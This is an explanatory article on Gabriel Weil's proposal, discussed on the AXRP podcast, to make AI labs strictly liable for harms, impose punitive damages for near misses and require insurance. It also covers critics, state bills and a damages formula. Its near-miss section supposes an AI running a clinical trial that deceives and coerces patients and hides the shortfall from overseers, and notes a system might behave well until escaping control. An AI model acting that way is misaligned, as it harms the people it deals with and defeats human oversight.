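# Gabriel Weil on AXRP episode 28: suing AI labs for catastrophic risk

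## What Weil proposed and why he prefers liability to rules and taxes

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants to use tort law, under which injured people sue those who harmed them, to make AI companies more careful about catastrophic risk. He mainly has in mind the labs that train and deploy the most capable AI systems. Weil (2024) set out the argument in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a draft dated 13 January. Daniel Filan interviewed him about it on episode 28 of his podcast, the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), published on 17 April 2024. Weil has since retitled the article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and it is forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027.

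Weil worked on climate policy before AI. His biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists posts at the Climate Leadership Council and the White House Council on Environmental Quality before he joined Touro University Law Center. In the AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says he teaches tort law and used to advocate a carbon tax. He had known the arguments about AI risk for more than a decade before he began working on them professionally, during a 2023 summer fellowship whose participants were mostly social scientists and philosophers.

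### The driver, the lab and the bet

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Careless driving, battery and the sale of a defective product can all be torts. Weil uses a commute to explain the economic purpose of tort suits. Someone choosing whether to drive, cycle or walk to work weighs money, time and health, and mostly chooses well because those effects fall on the commuter. But driving also pollutes the air and might kill a pedestrian. Economists call such harms externalities, meaning that they fall on people outside the transaction and the price of the trip does not reflect them.

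The two externalities need different remedies. Pollution does a little harm to each of a great many people, who cannot practically sue every driver, so a tax on gasoline works better. A collision has one victim and one driver, and a driver who expects to pay damages has a reason to slow down, put the phone away and skip trips that are not worth the risk. Damages also compensate the victim, but when the defendant is a private party, Weil regards that as a happy byproduct and cares mainly about what people do before the accident.

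An AI system can injure people who neither built it nor bought it, and Weil wants the lab to face the same incentive a driver does. He illustrates the lab's present incentive with a system that has a 50% chance of earning it $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Weil calls deploying it a good bet for the lab and a bad one for everybody else. He doesn't do the calculation, but it is easy to do using the roughly $10 million that US agencies assign to a statistical life when they weigh safety rules, a figure Filan mentions elsewhere in the interview.

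The lab's expected gain is half of $100 billion, or $50 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion and has 5,000 employees, and each life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of losing the company and everyone in it is an expected loss of about $1.05 million. For the world, the same chance applies to eight billion lives worth $80 quadrillion in total, an expected loss of $80 billion. The expected loss to the world is therefore larger than the $50 billion gain, even though the lab's own expected loss is far smaller than that gain.

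The estimate for the world is less certain than the estimate for the lab. If one counts only people now living and values each life at less than $6.25 million, the bet is worth taking for the world too. Weil also counts future generations, which makes the bet look much worse, while a full account would add whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay, which makes it look better. Whichever of these choices one makes, the lab bears about one part in 80,000 of the expected loss.

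Filan doubted this diagnosis. Many people who worry about AI, he said, put the chance of doom above 10%, at least for AI development as a whole, and at those odds a company's leaders have ample selfish reason to stop. If they carry on, they have probably misjudged the danger, and liability does little to correct that. Weil called this a fair critique and conceded that liability alone would not much worry a developer who doesn't believe in the risk. For that case he relied on compulsory insurance, which brings in an underwriter with money at stake.

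### Harm too large to sue for

Ordinary damages cannot correct a company's incentive to take catastrophic risks, because victims could not collect full compensation afterward. Weil calls such harm "practically non-compensable" and the risk of it uninsurable. It falls into three classes. Extinction would leave no plaintiff or defendant. A lesser catastrophe might leave survivors but no working courts. In the mildest class, the courts still work and victims can sue, but the award exceeds what the company or its insurer could pay, so the company goes bankrupt and the victims bear most of the loss.

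Bankruptcy limits how much liability can deter a company, and that limit is far below the harm the end of the world would cause. A company that can pay at most $50 billion would lose no more from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one.

Weil has not settled how large a harm must be before the risk of it counts as uninsurable. He told Filan that current insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, while his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. At $10 million a life, those figures correspond to about 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, though tort judgments tend to value a death at somewhat less than government agencies do. He would have courts start near the lower figure and raise it if a lab shows it can insure against more. If a lab shows it can buy a $100 billion policy, for example, the threshold moves to $100 billion. Ordinary compensatory damages, which make good the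 harm a plaintiff actually suffered, then cover everything below that amount, and only the risk of harm above it counts as uninsurable. This gives labs a reason to seek more coverage, since each increase means that more of the risk is handled through damages owed only if the harm occurs, instead of through a speculative calculation. But the scheme depends on the threshold, and the two candidates differ by a factor of a hundred. Weil said the question must be resolved before the proposal is fully ready to implement.

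Weil's proposal has three main parts. Labs would be strictly liable for harm their systems cause, so a plaintiff would not have to prove carelessness, on the theory that building such systems is an abnormally dangerous activity like blasting. If a system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could have done far worse, the people injured in this near miss could collect compensation for their losses plus punitive damages set to reflect the uninsurable risk the lab had taken. Labs would also have to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of Weil's February 2026 talk at Harvard, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, lists the same three elements and describes liability as the central pillar of AI governance.

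### Why not rules, and why not a tax

Most proposals for governing AI would have officials work out what makes a system dangerous and then require labs to take particular precautions. To write such rules, officials have to know which precautions work, and Weil thinks nobody knows that yet, including the labs. Regulators will therefore require some precautions that don't improve safety and omit others that would have improved it a good deal. Liability lets the labs, which have most of the expertise, work out which precautions to take. It also influences decisions that are hard to write into a rule. For example, if a lab thinks a release carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, Weil wants it to consider waiting six months for better tools to inspect the model's inner workings.

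Filan added that regulators must write rules before anyone has seen the system fail, whereas a court hears the case afterward, when everyone knows more. Weil agreed, and claimed further that liability demands less knowledge at every stage, because a court has to estimate how large the risk was, while a regulator must also know what to do about it.

The comparison makes liability look slightly better than it is. A regulator can require labs to report incidents or admit outside auditors with only a rough sense that the danger is serious. But a jury awarding punitive damages for a near miss has to quantify a catastrophe that did not happen, and the award will be off by the same factor as the jury's estimate. Weil answers that individual juries can be far off as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because labs respond to the average award they expect.

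Weil told Filan that regulation might be sufficient, and even better than liability, if regulators could require every measure that passes a cost-benefit test and none that fails it. He also likes the idea of licensing AI models, provided the regulator decides how much insurance a system needs instead of simply allowing or forbidding it.

The standard economic answer to an externality is a Pigouvian tax, set equal to the harm an activity does to others. Weil generally likes such taxes, but he thinks liability suits AI better. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can measure emissions and tax them. But a flood victim can't sue a particular emitter for the loss, because everyone in the world contributed to it. With AI, the victim will often be able to identify the system that did the harm, but there is no unit of risk to tax. Two models of the same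 size may carry very different risks because one lab took more care, and a tax on size would not reward that care.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money and time it takes to build a system that does what people want. Weil wants liability to act as a "misalignment tax" on labs that skip this work, and he hopes it would be the larger of the two. He concedes that an actual tax might work well if anyone could measure a system's danger at release, but then so would simply allowing or forbidding the system.

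### The exchange in *Lawfare*

Five weeks after the interview, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) gave tort law "an important, albeit subsidiary, role" in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, published in the online law and national security magazine *Lawfare*. They saw merit in tort law because courts judge case by case and need not update a rulebook as the technology changes, and because companies find it harder to capture courts in many states than one federal agency. But they would probably choose administrative regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. In their view, lawsuits would fill the gap until regulation arrives and supplement it afterward.

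Much of their case concerned a limit that Weil had described himself, which is that damages give a company no reason to avoid harms larger than its own worth. They added that legal doctrine develops slowly, since cases take years and most settle before judgment. They feared something like a winner's curse, in which the firm most wrongly convinced that its model is safe is the most eager to release it. They also worried that strict liability would discourage work whose benefits spill over to the public, and that judges and juries lack the expertise to decide such cases. Expert witnesses may not make up for that lack of expertise, because many of the leading researchers have close ties to the companies.

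*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, August 2024) answers most of these objections. Punitive damages in near misses get around the ceiling on damages. Legislatures can announce the liability rules in advance, so that labs respond to the expected liability before courts issue judgments. Insurers can restrain overconfident firms. If AI development benefits the public, governments should subsidize those benefits directly, because excusing labs from paying for the harm they cause is a poorly targeted subsidy. Regulators need expertise too, since they have to estimate the same risks as courts, but earlier and with less evidence.

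These answers are coherent, but several of them need a statute. Courts today generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil told Filan that he did not expect judges to drop that requirement on their own. Courts also cannot impose an insurance mandate. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about what existing tort law can do about catastrophe, and Weil largely concedes this. His claim is about a reformed tort law, which depends on legislatures whose grasp of AI he doubts. His approach would require less of them than a regulator's rulebook would, because they would have to enact a rule about who pays but would not have to specify how to build a safe model.

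Weil also concedes that liability has several gaps. Election interference and disinformation seldom give any one person a legal claim. If Meta published a model, Chinese labs learned from it, and OpenAI then rushed out a harmful system to stay ahead, no court would hold Meta responsible. He therefore says that open release may need direct regulation. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil adds that safety research is a public good. Any lab can use a published finding without paying for it, so even a lab facing full liability will do less of this research than would be best for society, and prizes or grants have to fund the rest.

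Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2024 *Lawfare* article with two others, has since hardened his position. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls tort liability inadequate and in some respects "actively perverse", and calls for robust regulation in advance. The 2024 article had already described one perverse effect, which is that a lab that fears a negligence suit may avoid investigating its model's dangers because the findings could become evidence against it. The remedies it listed included strict liability for certain kinds of risk, which is also part of Weil's proposal.

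### Keeping the lawsuits alive

Weil accepts regulation as long as it does not displace lawsuits. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, which a federal statute can override, or "preempt". Even when a statute does not explicitly preempt tort law, judges sometimes infer that it does, either because the two conflict or because the regulatory scheme covers a subject so fully that they take it to have "occupied the field". A federal statute meant to make AI safer could therefore remove the labs' liability. Congress could prevent this by including a savings clause, which states that the statute has no preemptive effect. Van der Merwe and colleagues share some of this concern. They called a broad, unconditional liability shield for AI companies ill-advised, and urged caution even about shields for companies that comply with regulations.

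In 2025 the House included in its budget reconciliation bill a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, without putting federal rules in its place. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, defended the moratorium as a way to spare companies a patchwork of state laws. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that it would remove emerging state accountability and replace it with none. He argued that liability suits a field where people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because nobody has to settle that question beforehand and what companies owe grows with the harm that actually occurs. He added that strict liability would not create a patchwork, because it prescribes no conduct and so gives companies no differing state rules to comply with.

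That is right about compliance, but liability exposure could still vary a good deal by state. States would differ on whether to adopt strict liability, and, as Weil explained to Filan, they already differ on whether a plaintiff can collect the whole judgment from any one of several defendants. He accepts that there is a case for uniform federal liability rules, but he opposes federal law that removes state liability without replacing it.

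No such moratorium is in force in December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws in the past year were not statutes. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge those laws in court. A White House framework followed in March. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Weil wants savings clauses to block this kind of inference.

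Congress has moved toward something narrower. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a cosponsor, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Its savings clauses preserve generally applicable law, so an ordinary negligence suit should survive. A state statute making labs strictly liable for harm appears to fall outside the three barred areas, but it could not rely on the protection for generally applicable law because it would apply specifically to AI.

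Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Trahan now wants the bill to set a minimum standard that leaves more protective state laws in place. A state that adopted Weil's rules could then expect to keep them, if whoever compares them with the federal standard agrees that they protect people more.

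## Strict liability: is building advanced AI an abnormally dangerous activity?

A victim can collect damages only if a court finds the lab liable. The three main grounds for liability in American tort law are negligence, products liability, and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Weil thinks only the last would reliably make a lab liable for harm its system caused that nobody knew how to prevent.

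### Negligence and products liability

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In practice, Weil explained in the AXRP interview, this means pointing to a specific precaution that the defendant should have taken. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether someone driving alone needed an SUV instead of a compact car.

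Weil expects courts to treat labs the same way. A plaintiff might win by showing that Meta skipped a standard precaution that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both take. A lab's failure to follow safety guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, would also be evidence of carelessness. But a plaintiff could not usually argue that the lab should have built a different kind of AI or held the system back. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, the plaintiff cannot point to a precaution the lab failed to take.

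Products liability applies to commercial sellers of products with manufacturing defects, inadequate warnings or defective designs. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own specifications, and the seller is liable for it even if its quality control was reasonable. For AI, that would mean shipping a copy of a model with the wrong weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which Weil does not think is the danger. A good warning does not make a misaligned system safe. For a design defect, the plaintiff typically has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, and a plaintiff who cannot name a missing precaution will have just as much trouble describing a safer model.

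This is less true in states where courts ask whether a product was as safe as consumers expect. Ramakrishnan calls that test arguably the only genuinely strict form of liability for bad design. A plaintiff could win under it without knowing how to build a better model. But products liability does not cover a system a lab uses only internally, and no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), that would have legislatures declare that existing rules have produced inconsistent results for software and AI.

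### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives two examples of strict liability. If rubble from a neighbor's blasting hits you, or a neighbor's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbor owes you compensation however careful he was. Courts use the Restatements to help decide which other activities carry strict liability. The Restatements are summaries of American common law written by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars. They do not bind courts, but many courts adopt their tests.

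Section 520 of the Second Restatement, published in 1977, tells judges to weigh six factors:

- whether the activity carries a high degree of risk to people or property
- how likely it is that any resulting harm will be great
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

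Section 20 of the Third Restatement, published in 2010, reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Location and value to the community are no longer separate factors.

The factor about reasonable care fits advanced AI best. Weil has in mind systems with unpredictable capabilities and goals that their developers cannot control. If no known precaution makes such a system safe, reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, so building it might qualify as abnormally dangerous. Negligence suits against the developers would fail for the same reason. The gravity of the possible harm also supports strict liability, because the Second Restatement's commentary allows a comparatively small chance of harm to suffice when the harm would be as great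 as a nuclear explosion. Location matters little for software that people can use from anywhere.

A judge would still have to believe that the risk is real and, under the Second Restatement's test, would also weigh it against AI's benefits. Weil says that treating AI training and deployment as abnormally dangerous would apply existing doctrine to a new case rather than depart radically from it. But he told Filan that courts are unlikely to classify any software development this way by default, because they are not yet persuaded of AI risk. Elsewhere in the interview he was "mildly optimistic" that they would change their view. He noted that courts have sometimes changed tort law in plaintiffs' favor, whereas legislative reforms almost always make suing harder.

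Other scholars have reached Weil's conclusion by similar reasoning. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators acknowledge they do not know what it can do.

### Who pays, and for what

Filan asked what happens if company A trains a large model, B fine-tunes it for a particular task, and C deploys a version that hurts someone. Weil answered that the victim could potentially sue all three. A judge would decide which of them had done something abnormally dangerous. Those companies would be strictly liable, and the victim would have to prove that the others were negligent. In most states the victim could collect the whole judgment from any liable company, which could then recover part of it from the other liable companies.

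Even under strict liability, the victim must show proximate cause, meaning that the harm was sufficiently connected to the danger. Suppose one driver carelessly cuts off another, who brakes, loses 30 seconds and gets hit at an intersection two miles later. The collision would not have happened without the first driver's carelessness, but a court would not make that driver pay for it because it was not a foreseeable result.

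For AI, the outcome depends on how specifically a court describes the harm. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked publicly about the danger of misaligned AI, so he could hardly call that danger unforeseeable. But the particular way a misaligned system hurts someone will almost certainly be unforeseeable. Courts require only the general type of harm to be foreseeable, which helps plaintiffs but leaves judges a good deal of discretion. Weil said there is no single precedent he could ask them to change. He wants them to describe the harm in fairly general terms, and he expects the results to vary from case to case.

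### Objections to treating AI like blasting

Ramakrishnan thinks courts should rely on negligence instead. His first argument is that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on people who sell dangerous things, rather than use them. The Third Restatement's commentary gives the example of guns, where the danger comes from improper use and not from the sale. A lab that sells access to its model looks more like a gun dealer than like someone who uses explosives.

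Weil could reply that when a model is misaligned, the user did nothing improper. A lab that serves its model over the internet also keeps control of it while it runs, so the lab is closer to a company setting off explosives than to a shop selling them. This reply is fairly good for misalignment but much weaker for misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into someone's crypto wallet. He doubts that any court would hold the developer liable just because the model taught the novice well.

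Weil can avoid that result by limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan accepts that this is a better rule but doubts anyone can draw the line clearly. Even if autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure are abnormally dangerous, it is unclear whether finding flaws in sophisticated code is too, or finding them in simple code. He argues that these abilities differ only in how much risk they create, which courts already consider in negligence cases. But courts face a similar problem whenever they decide whether an activity is enough like blasting to be abnormally dangerous, and a legislature could settle much of it with numerical thresholds.

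Dangerous capabilities may also become common, and under the Third Restatement an activity in common usage cannot be abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of the company's newest model within 18 months. Weil's best answer is to define the activity as training and deploying models at the frontier, which only a few companies can afford to do at any given time. However, the Third Restatement's commentary treats gas mains and electric wires as common even when a single company runs them, because they reach most buildings in a community. A judge who applied that reasoning to a widely used chatbot could reject Weil's argument even if only five labs could build one.

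#### Benefits that labs do not capture

Ramakrishnan's most important objection is that strict liability makes a lab pay for all the harm it causes, even though it captures only part of the benefit. Suppose a model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine are worth $10 million to the public and earn the lab $1 million, but a few users misuse them and cause $3 million of harm. The public is $7 million better off, but under strict liability the lab loses $2 million and has good reason to make the model refuse such questions. Under negligence, a court that judged correctly would find the lab justified in letting the model answer, and the lab would keep its $1 million.

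Weil would respond to this with the subsidies he proposed in *Lawfare*, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect the lab's decision. If the government gave the lab $50 million to develop AI, the lab would still lose $2 million by answering questions about doses. Only a payment tied to those answers would change that. Officials would need a great deal of expertise to design such payments for every useful thing a model can do, and Ramakrishnan does not expect any legislature to try.

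Ramakrishnan makes the stronger case where the same answer helps most users and enables a few to do harm. His argument is less persuasive for a system that pursues goals nobody gave it, since the public gains nothing from the misbehavior itself. Even there, a lab might respond by withholding a useful model that it cannot fix. Some of the most dangerous capabilities are also useful. Ramakrishnan points out that an openly released hacking model could help defenders more than attackers, in which case a rule that ignored the benefit would discourage a release that made people safer.

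Much of the other recent criticism targets a broader rule than Weil's. In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harms because an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot do not pose the same risk, but he favors tailored legislation for AI activities that could cause a catastrophe. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey likewise want different rules for different uses and harms, including strict liability for some.

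#### Whether negligence can reach the decision to release

Weil returned to the gap in negligence law in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript dated July 2026. In the passages Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from emergent behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent. He says negligence law "has no purchase" on these failures because a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution the lab should have taken.

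Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court can find that releasing a dangerous model was itself careless, even if nothing could have made the model safer. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case from 1951 about a stray cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, nobody should play it there. Courts let drivers take needless trips because social norms permit it, but no such norm protects a company that releases a model it cannot control.

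He adds that he found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged his suicide, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. A developer that admitted it could not reduce the risk would risk punitive damages.

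This is a good answer to the claim that negligence can never reach the decision to release a model. But Weil can still make a narrower point about releases that a jury would find reasonable. Suppose a model is expected to do $40 million of harm and far more good. A new safety technique that costs $5 million would halve the expected harm, but no plaintiff or expert witness has thought of it. Under strict liability, the lab can expect to save $15 million by finding and using the technique. Under negligence, it has much less reason to look, because no plaintiff would know to fault it for omitting the technique.

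Ramakrishnan would narrow the gap by changing negligence law. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness without further evidence. A stronger version would require the lab to prove it had been careful. Victims of such malfunctions would then win more often without identifying the lab's mistake, but a lab that persuaded the jury it had been careful would still owe nothing. The effect would also depend on what counts as a malfunction. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns of a similar problem in products liability, where any accident could count as a malfunction because developers often write safety goals as absolute instructions, such as "do not crash". He calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

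### Bills in the states

Legislatures can declare an activity abnormally dangerous regardless of the Restatements' provisions on sellers and common usage. In mid-2026 Ramakrishnan wrote that ordinary negligence was the only kind of tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers, and no state appears to have enacted strict liability for them since. California has passed a narrower law that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

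Rhode Island legislators have tried twice to go further. *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and versions derived from them. Developers would have been strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model. But the victim would have had to show that the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. The victim would also have had to show that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

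The bill therefore would not impose strict liability in many of Ramakrishnan's examples. A thief who uses a model to rob someone intends the harm, so the developer would not be strictly liable. Developers could also avoid liability by showing that the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, which would protect the developer of a medical model that made a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis. The lab's liability is strict in that its own care is irrelevant, but a court must still judge the model's conduct much as it would judge a person's.

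Weil told Filan in 2024 that he was talking to state legislators about his ideas. He later praised a Rhode Island bill on AI liability as "balanced" and "innovation-friendly" in the General Assembly's press release *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), but the release doesn't show that he advised on the text. FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) records that a House committee held the bill for further study in February 2025, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists the Senate version as dead in June.

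BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) shows that legislators reintroduced the measure in February 2026 and sent it to committee. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee in March to oppose it. A similar New York bill was in committee in January, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). Weil also suggested putting strict liability on the ballot in California, where voters can pass laws directly.

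The Future of Life Institute published a different model bill on 24 July 2026. Tsalidis, in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would have a state declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. It covers companies that have carried out a training run above 10^26 operations and that develop or control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. They would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

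- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Whether A, B or C was liable would depend on who had trained at that scale. A would be liable, and so would B if it also met the definition of a frontier developer and had materially enhanced the model. Universities and unaffiliated companies that only deploy the model would be exempt, although victims could still sue them under other laws. Ramakrishnan describes a university that carelessly fine-tunes a lab's model to diagnose rare diseases, and thinks it would be wrong to make the lab pay. If enough patients died, the ARCH Act could make the lab strictly liable, while victims suing the university would have to prove negligence.

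The casualty thresholds also apply to the total from a developer's models over any 12 months, so the deaths need not come from a single disaster. If millions of people asked a chatbot about their health, 100 fatal mistakes in a year could trigger strict liability, even if its advice had saved many more lives. The bill is therefore more open than Rhode Island's to the objection about uncaptured benefits, although its stated purpose is to deal with catastrophes.

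The ARCH Act adopts Weil's strict liability but not his insurance requirement or his punitive damages for near misses. If a model injured 300 people while attempting something far worse, the harm would fall below the bill's injury threshold. Unless it met another threshold, the victims would have to rely on existing law. Damages for 100 deaths would come to roughly $1 billion, which existing insurance policies can cover. The bill would therefore help victims of large disasters that a lab can still pay for, but it would not address uninsurable risk.

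Illinois legislators have considered using similar thresholds to protect labs. Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026) describes a bill that would shield a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. On 22 May the Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee.

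## Punitive damages for near misses

Suppose an AI system is running a clinical trial for a risky new drug and cannot recruit enough patients honestly. It deceives some patients into joining and coerces others, instead of telling the people who oversee the study about the shortfall. A few hundred of these patients suffer the side effects that made recruitment difficult, and they sue.

Weil uses this example, in the AXRP interview and elsewhere, to illustrate a near miss. Nobody wanted the system to lie. It had learned to complete the trial but not to do so honestly, and people noticed, perhaps because its goals were limited to the trial's results. A system with larger goals and a better grasp of its situation might have behaved well until it could escape human control. The companies that trained and deployed the system presumably thought it was aligned, but Weil doubts they could have put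 the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million.

Compensating the patients would make the lab pay for the side effects but not for the larger risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe had happened, nobody could have collected damages for it. Weil would therefore make the lab pay for the risk now, while there are still plaintiffs, courts and a solvent defendant, which he calls "pulling forward" the liability. When Filan asked whether criminal law does anything similar, Weil pointed out that attempted murder brings a longer sentence than an assault in which the attacker did not mean to kill.

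Under Weil's standard, the jury would estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have when the lab decided to train or deploy the system, using the information the lab had or should have had. Hindsight could mislead jurors in either direction. The failure suggests that the system was misaligned, which makes a catastrophe seem more likely, but the lab will now withdraw or retrain it, so that system will probably never cause one. A lab with good grounds to believe its system's goals were narrow might owe little under this standard.

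### The formula

Weil gives the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post that accompanies his paper:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive damages one plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the lab's decision, which is the probability of each catastrophe times its cost, added together.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
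- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the lab's decision.
- EP is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, meaning the percentage fall in uninsurable risk for each one percent fall in that injury.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury to patients also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. The last fraction in the formula therefore assigns more of the punitive damages to injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A patient deceived by the system would collect more than one given the wrong dose because of a rounding error. The shares add up to N only if the average elasticity is weighted toward larger harms.

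Weil gave Filan the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a million deaths and a one-in-a-million risk of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million a life. The second amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people now alive. N is the sum of the two, $81 billion.

Suppose 300 patients have claims of $1 million each and their injuries have average elasticity, so that EP/EA is 1. If CT is the $300 million of harm they suffered, each patient receives one three-hundredth of $81 billion, or $270 million, on top of the $1 million in compensation. The patients don't need the extra $270 million to be fully compensated, and the lab's incentive is the same whoever receives it. Weil suggests diverting part of it to an AI safety fund.

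### Expected harm or actual harm

The $270 million figure depends on the meaning of CT, which is ambiguous. Weil's post defines CT as the compensable harm expected from the lab's conduct, but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done, because the lab will presumably withdraw the system after a near miss. In this example, the two amounts are equal only if the near miss was certain to happen.

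Suppose the harm to the 300 patients had a 10% chance of happening and was the only compensable harm the system might do. The expected compensable harm was $30 million, and each $1 million claim is one-thirtieth of that. Each patient would therefore receive one-thirtieth of N, or $2.7 billion, and all 300 would receive $810 billion. A lab with a 10% chance of paying $810 billion expects to pay $81 billion, which equals N. If the court uses the $300 million of actual harm instead of the expected harm, the total award is $81 billion and the lab expects to pay only $8.1 billion.

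Weil wants labs to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, so he needs the first reading. The second would also reward a lab for preventing near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. A lab that cut the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5% would halve its expected punitive damages while N stayed the same.

The first reading follows an established argument in the economics of law. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts seeking to deter harm should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If victims manage to sue a polluter for only one spill in four, the polluter should pay four times the harm when they do. In Weil's case, the lab escapes liability if no near miss occurs, so the court divides $81 billion by 10%. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*,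 calls dividing the harm by the probability of punishment the conventional wisdom, but finds that it does not produce the best level of deterrence under some ways of setting penalties.

The larger award is also harder to collect. In this example, near misses are 1,000 times as likely as the disaster that kills a million people. Of the $810 billion, that disaster accounts for $10 billion, which is about the most an insurance policy can cover, and extinction accounts for the rest. If a lab could pay only $100 billion, it would pay no more for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction than for a chance of about one in eight million. Weil acknowledges this limit, saying that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten they probably cannot deter the most extreme risks.

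Charging labs in advance would avoid this dependence on near misses. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. The government would survey experts, including the labs, and pay more for answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. Under this method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to. Labs would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a lab's own answer when setting its fee. The fee in this example would be $81 billion, a tenth of the award under the first reading, but few labs could pay that either.

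### Noisy juries and Hanson's checklist

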